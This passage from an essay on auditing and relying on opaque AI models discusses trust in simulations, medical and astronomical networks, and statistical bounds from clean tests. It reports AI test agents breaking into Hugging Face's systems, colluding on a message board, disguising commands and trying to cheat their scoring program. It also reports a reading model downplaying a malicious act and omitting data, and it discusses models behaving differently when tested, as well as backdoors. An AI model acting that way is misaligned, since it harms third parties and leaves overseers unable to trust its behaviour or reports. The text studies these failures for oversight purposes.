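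The experiments do not refute Casper and colleagues, because they tested access only up to the model's activations. They did not include computing gradients, fine-tuning the model, or reading training data and internal documents, the forms of access on which Casper and colleagues rely most. The experiments do weaken the case for discussing access alone. An auditor who could see every layer but make only four queries would estimate a fairness gap badly, and no number of queries would help an auditor who received only a dishonest vendor's answers.

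### The Hugging Face investigation

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how these resources combine in practice. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to find out how the agents had behaved. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

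They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed.

#### What the data allowed

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, one person reading without a break would need about seven years to finish them all.

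So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, the agents could in principle read the same amount of text in a few minutes.

The data were good enough to answer the main factual questions. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked, so that they could cheat it. At least 96 transcripts contained commands the agents had disguised, all apparently small tests. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant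 activity on the board.

OpenAI's method of selecting data affected what the investigators could learn. It first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is likely to miss agents that read the board but took no part in the attack. After the investigators described the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, regardless of what they did there. METR says the additional data substantially deepened its understanding. Several of the earlier experiments were never repeated on the full set.

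#### What remained out of reach

The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Transcripts record only what the agents did in one situation, so someone would have to run the model again to learn whether they would have done something worse in another. That question was outside the agreed scope in any case.

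The same was true of the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, including into the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

Using computing power to read the transcripts also created problems. The AI agents that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind the remaining 5 per cent or so of the agents under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once played down an obviously malicious act. Another time it left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for a while. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule it out and could check only a small part of its work by hand.

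OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It praises OpenAI for sharing so much and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, also appeared on LessWrong, where a commenter objected to the terms. The commenter asked for the kind of access and editorial independence given to the American agency that investigates air crashes.

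METR's account partly supports the objection. Its researchers stand by their conclusions, but they say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had this concern.

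## Whether a system can be relied on without being understood

Even an auditor with full access to a network may be unable to explain how it reaches its answers, and a hospital considering the network still has to decide whether to use it. Some philosophers think the hospital may use it if there is good evidence that it is reliable. Others think important decisions call for a model people can understand.

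### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2019) defend the first view for computer simulations. They start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, its next cup will probably be good, and the drinker does not need to know how the machine works.

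Computational reliabilism applies this idea to computer simulations. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman requires only that a process be reliable, not that anyone has checked it. Durán and Formanek also require reasons to believe that it is reliable, because scientists put so much work into checking their simulations and the checks can themselves be faulty. They admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

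They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The table adds what each would involve for the hospital's network.

| Source | For a simulation | For the hospital's network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements | Check the code, and compare predictions with what happened to patients outside the training data |
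| Robustness analysis | See whether models with different structures agree | Train networks with different architectures and compare their predictions |
| History of use | Look at past successes and failures | Look at the network's record in other hospitals |
| Expert knowledge | Ask specialists whether the results are plausible | Ask doctors whether the predictions are plausible |

"Verification" here means checking a program against the scientists' own mathematical model, not proving a property of a network. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge on its own a weak source, and verification and validation a stronger one because they rest on mathematics. This source is somewhat weaker for a trained network, which has to be checked mostly through validation because there are no equations for readmission to compare its weights with.

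Robustness analysis is also weaker for networks. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that follows individual people and another that follows the movement of populations. Their structures differ so much that a shared result is unlikely to come from a quirk of either. Two networks trained on the same patient records are less independent. If night-time blood tests predict readmission in those records, both networks may learn to rely on them.

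### Reliable results in medicine

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply computational reliabilism to medical AI and argue that transparency is no substitute for it. Suppose engineers build a second program to show how a skin cancer classifier uses the size, shape and colour of a mole to reach each diagnosis. The doctor has to trust that the second program describes the classifier correctly, though it may have left out something important. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan cite work that supports this worry, in which leading explanation methods gave wrong answers, disagreed with one another, or failed when somebody tried to fool them.

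The argument holds against explanations that engineers add to an opaque model, but not against the ten-item scoring rule, which needs no second program to explain it.

Durán and Jongsma also distinguish between believing a result and acting on it. In their view, reliability is necessary to justify a decision but not sufficient. A doctor may have good reason to believe that a patient's risk is 81 per cent and still have to ask what the patient wants and who will be responsible for a mistake.

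Grote and colleagues object that a model's history of use and experts' trust in it count as evidence only where people already agree on how to use such models. Judges, for instance, do not agree on how much weight to give a computer's risk score. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the standards it is supposed to provide.

The hospital could partly answer this objection by running the network for a year without showing doctors its predictions, then comparing them with what happened. That would give it a record without any agreement about how to use the predictions, but would not show whether doctors make better decisions once they see the predictions. To test that, Grote and colleagues would ideally want randomised trials like those for new drugs, although they warn that such trials are harder to design for AI.

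### Checking the output instead of the model

Sometimes people can check what a network produces without knowing how it produced it. Duede distinguishes the context of discovery, in which scientists look for promising ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is right. The mathematicians who used a network to study knots went on to prove a theorem, and the proof does not depend on the network.

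His second example is a network that scientists trained to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The scientists then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant. An improved theory could now be justified by its own physics and forecasts, whether or not the network represented any of the three.

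Duede is much less optimistic when the network's output is itself the finding, or the basis for a high-stakes decision. He thinks that accuracy on test data is less than most disciplines require, and that nobody has yet established another way to justify such outputs without knowing the network's logic. Here he disagrees with Durán and Formanek. The doctor is in the harder position, because she must decide whether to send her patient home before she can find out whether he will be readmitted.

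Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with an opaque model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

- One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding.
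- Another, Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that it relied partly on which tests doctors had ordered, so the link to the diseases themselves is uncertain.
- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but some of the features it used were matters of grooming and how people pose for such photographs.

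The third network's accuracy does not help answer its developers' question. However, Sullivan is discussing understanding, and a model with a poor link to the phenomenon it models may still predict well. Deep Patient outperformed competing models, but its predictions may depend on doctors' habits and get worse when those habits change.

Sullivan says that researchers still need some idea of what a network responds to, so that they can, for instance, rule out one that recognises wolves by the snow behind them.

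### Black holes and asteroids

Doboszewski and Elder set out conditions for trusting opaque methods in astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide group of radio telescopes, collects too little information to determine a unique picture of a black hole, so its scientists use algorithms to fill the gaps. They also collect data faster than they can analyse them. Their 2019 image used observations from 2017, and machine learning could shorten the delay.

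Doboszewski and Elder begin with an easier case. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images, and researchers used their classifications to train a network, which then searched the whole archive. It identified 2,487 possible new trails, of which the researchers confirmed 1,701. Nearly a third were not confirmed, so the network's output alone would not have been enough. The confirmed trails can be trusted because people checked them, regardless of how the network found them. But the check does not show how many trails the network missed.

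Their conditions for relying on an opaque method are roughly these.

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Scientists keep track of biases that their choices may have introduced.
3. They first test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means.
4. If they go beyond that domain, the results agree with those of independent methods.

A method called PRIMO fails the last condition, although it is less opaque than a deep network. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original. The extra detail comes from patterns in the simulations, and no independent method can yet confirm it, so Doboszewski and Elder do not consider it reliable. The simulations describe M87's black hole fairly well, but none passes all 11 of the tests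 that astronomers set for the one at the centre of our own galaxy, so training on simulations would be riskier there.

The comparison shows that a fairly transparent method can deserve less trust than an opaque one whose results people can check. Doboszewski and Elder describe astronomy as a low-stakes setting and accept that there are good reasons to prefer interpretable models in criminal justice. They do not claim that the same conditions are enough to justify trust in a court or a hospital.

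### What a run of clean tests proves

Good performance on the training data is not by itself evidence of reliability. Grote and colleagues point out that a deep network can fit random noise almost perfectly and then fail on new data. Computational reliabilists can agree, since validation means testing on new data, but it is harder to say how much such a test can prove.

Suppose a chatbot answers n medical questions without a dangerous mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

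(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A chatbot that fails more often than this would make at least one mistake in more than 95 per cent of tests of length n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
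| 3 billion | 1 per billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the test cannot show that. One mistake in the million trials would raise the bound to about 4.7 per million.

This calculation is the best argument for relying on a system without understanding it. It uses no information about how the system works, so it gives the same answer for a ten-item rule and a model with a trillion parameters.

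Gathering this evidence also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to judge every answer. At a minute each, a million answers would take one person almost two years without a break. If the judge overlooks half of the dangerous mistakes, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The trials also have to be independent, and the developer must not use them to choose the model. Grote and colleagues stress that the usual guarantee holds only for a test set that nobody looked at during development. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot, each of which fails on 1 per cent of questions. Any one version has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one will have a clean record is about 63 per cent. If the developer releases that version and reports its record, the record is due to luck, because the version still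 fails on 1 per cent of questions.

### When the inputs change

The 3/n bound applies only to inputs from the same population as the test questions. Suppose the chatbot always gives the wrong dose for one drug, which comes up in one test question in a thousand. The chatbot would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests. On a ward where half the questions concern that drug, it would be wrong half the time.

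Populations change for ordinary reasons. Grote and colleagues mention that COVID-19 mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Using a model can also change the outcome it predicts. If the hospital keeps high-risk patients longer, fewer of them will come back, and the network will seem to have overestimated their risk.

It can be hard to tell in advance which changes in its inputs will make a system fail. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 per cent. When researchers gave it galaxies from a different simulation program, it could not do the task. Because the network is opaque, nobody could easily tell which difference between the two programs mattered.

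Test results don't predict how often a system will fail when an adversary chooses its inputs. A failure that occurs on one random input in a trillion will almost certainly not appear in a million random tests, but an adversary who finds that input can send it every time and get a failure rate of 100 per cent. Backdoors with rare triggers create the same problem.

### When the model behaves differently under test

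The bound also assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of tests as tests and never fails on those. Only one trial in a hundred then provides evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the bound rises from 3/n to 300/n. After a million clean trials, a model used a billion times a day could still fail 300,000 times a day. If it recognised every test, no number of clean trials would bound its failure rate in use.

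There is some evidence that current models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. During staged evaluations, Gurnee and colleagues' lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as artificial, but not that it behaved better as a result. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were clearly responding to being scored, but instead of hiding a fault, they behaved worse during the test than their developer wanted.

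These findings make the assumption doubtful, but they do not show how often a released model behaves better in tests than in use. Measuring that rate is difficult because researchers would need to compare the tests with a fair sample of real use and judge both the same way.

The hospital can avoid much of the problem by drawing its test cases from recent patients and presenting them exactly as it would present new ones. This is harder for an AI agent that runs commands on a computer, since its testers usually have to build an artificial environment. Good behaviour in such a test proves less, so evidence from inside the model is more valuable, though not decisive, because the lens is incomplete.

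### The case for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. According to Doboszewski and Elder, she objects that such an explanation comes from a second model that imitates the first one's outputs, so it shows only one way the opaque model might work.

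One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica argued that it was biased against Black people. Critics replied that the journalists could reproduce COMPAS's results with their own model but could not show that COMPAS reached them in the same way. If the courts had used a published scoring rule, anyone could have looked up which factors it counted.

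The usual reply is that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin denies this as a general rule and says that, with more work, developers can usually build an interpretable model that matches an opaque one's accuracy. The evidence that Doboszewski and Elder collect is mixed. A 2018 review of deep learning in particle physics says that researchers can expect a trade-off between performance and interpretability whenever they use neural networks. A 2022 study of star clusters found that interpretable machine learning could produce catalogues about as good as the existing ones. However, astronomers had made those catalogues with older statistical methods, so the study does not show that an interpretable model can match a deep network.

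The aftershock research supports both sides. The network was much more accurate than the existing theory, but three physical quantities explained nearly all of its predictions. A simple model based on them might therefore have done almost as well. Yet the scientists learned which quantities to use by studying the network.

A small loss of accuracy may also be worth accepting. Suppose the hospital's network is right about 86 per cent of patients and the scoring rule is right about 84 per cent. Among 10,000 patients, the network makes 1,400 mistakes and the rule makes 1,600. If doctors can see why the rule went wrong and correct a quarter of its mistakes, 1,200 remain, which is fewer than the network's 1,400.

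It would take a trial to show whether doctors would correct that many. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of medical research, reports that explanations may raise doctors' trust in an AI system, lower it or leave it unchanged. That finding concerns explanations that developers add afterwards, so a simple rule might do better, but people can also trust a rule too much because they understand it.

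### Matching the model to the use

Reliance without understanding is easiest to defend when somebody can check each output before it does harm, as the mathematicians and the asteroid researchers did. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a military example. A system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human who reviews the video sees the mistake. If the same system controls a weapon that fires on its own, nobody can catch the mistake before the weapon fires. Wood and Rebera argue that people with good training and judgement can use opaque systems responsibly, but acknowledge that a human supervisor may be too slow or too ready to defer to the machine.

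Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions about individuals that depend on a few named facts, such as probation or early discharge from hospital. A simple rule may be nearly as accurate there, and the person affected can point out if one of the facts is wrong. Her argument is weaker for photographs of moles, since nobody can write a short rule about millions of pixels. A clinic could use an opaque classifier if it had tested the classifier on patients like its own. Biopsies would check the moles that the classifier flags, but the clinic would also have to follow up some of the moles it classifies as healthy.

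Developers do not yet have an interpretable model as capable as a general chatbot or agent, and these systems are also hard to test. Grote and colleagues ask whether anyone can test a model on unseen data if it learned from virtually the whole internet, or estimate its performance precisely when its uses have no clear limits. A company can narrow the problem by restricting the system to one task and checking a random sample of its real work, but the evidence then covers only that task.

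The hospital could reasonably use both of its models. If the scoring rule is nearly as accurate, doctors should use it to help decide who goes home, because they and their patients can question it. The network could pick out extra patients for a nurse to call the next day, on top of those she would have called anyway. A wrong prediction would then usually lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary call.
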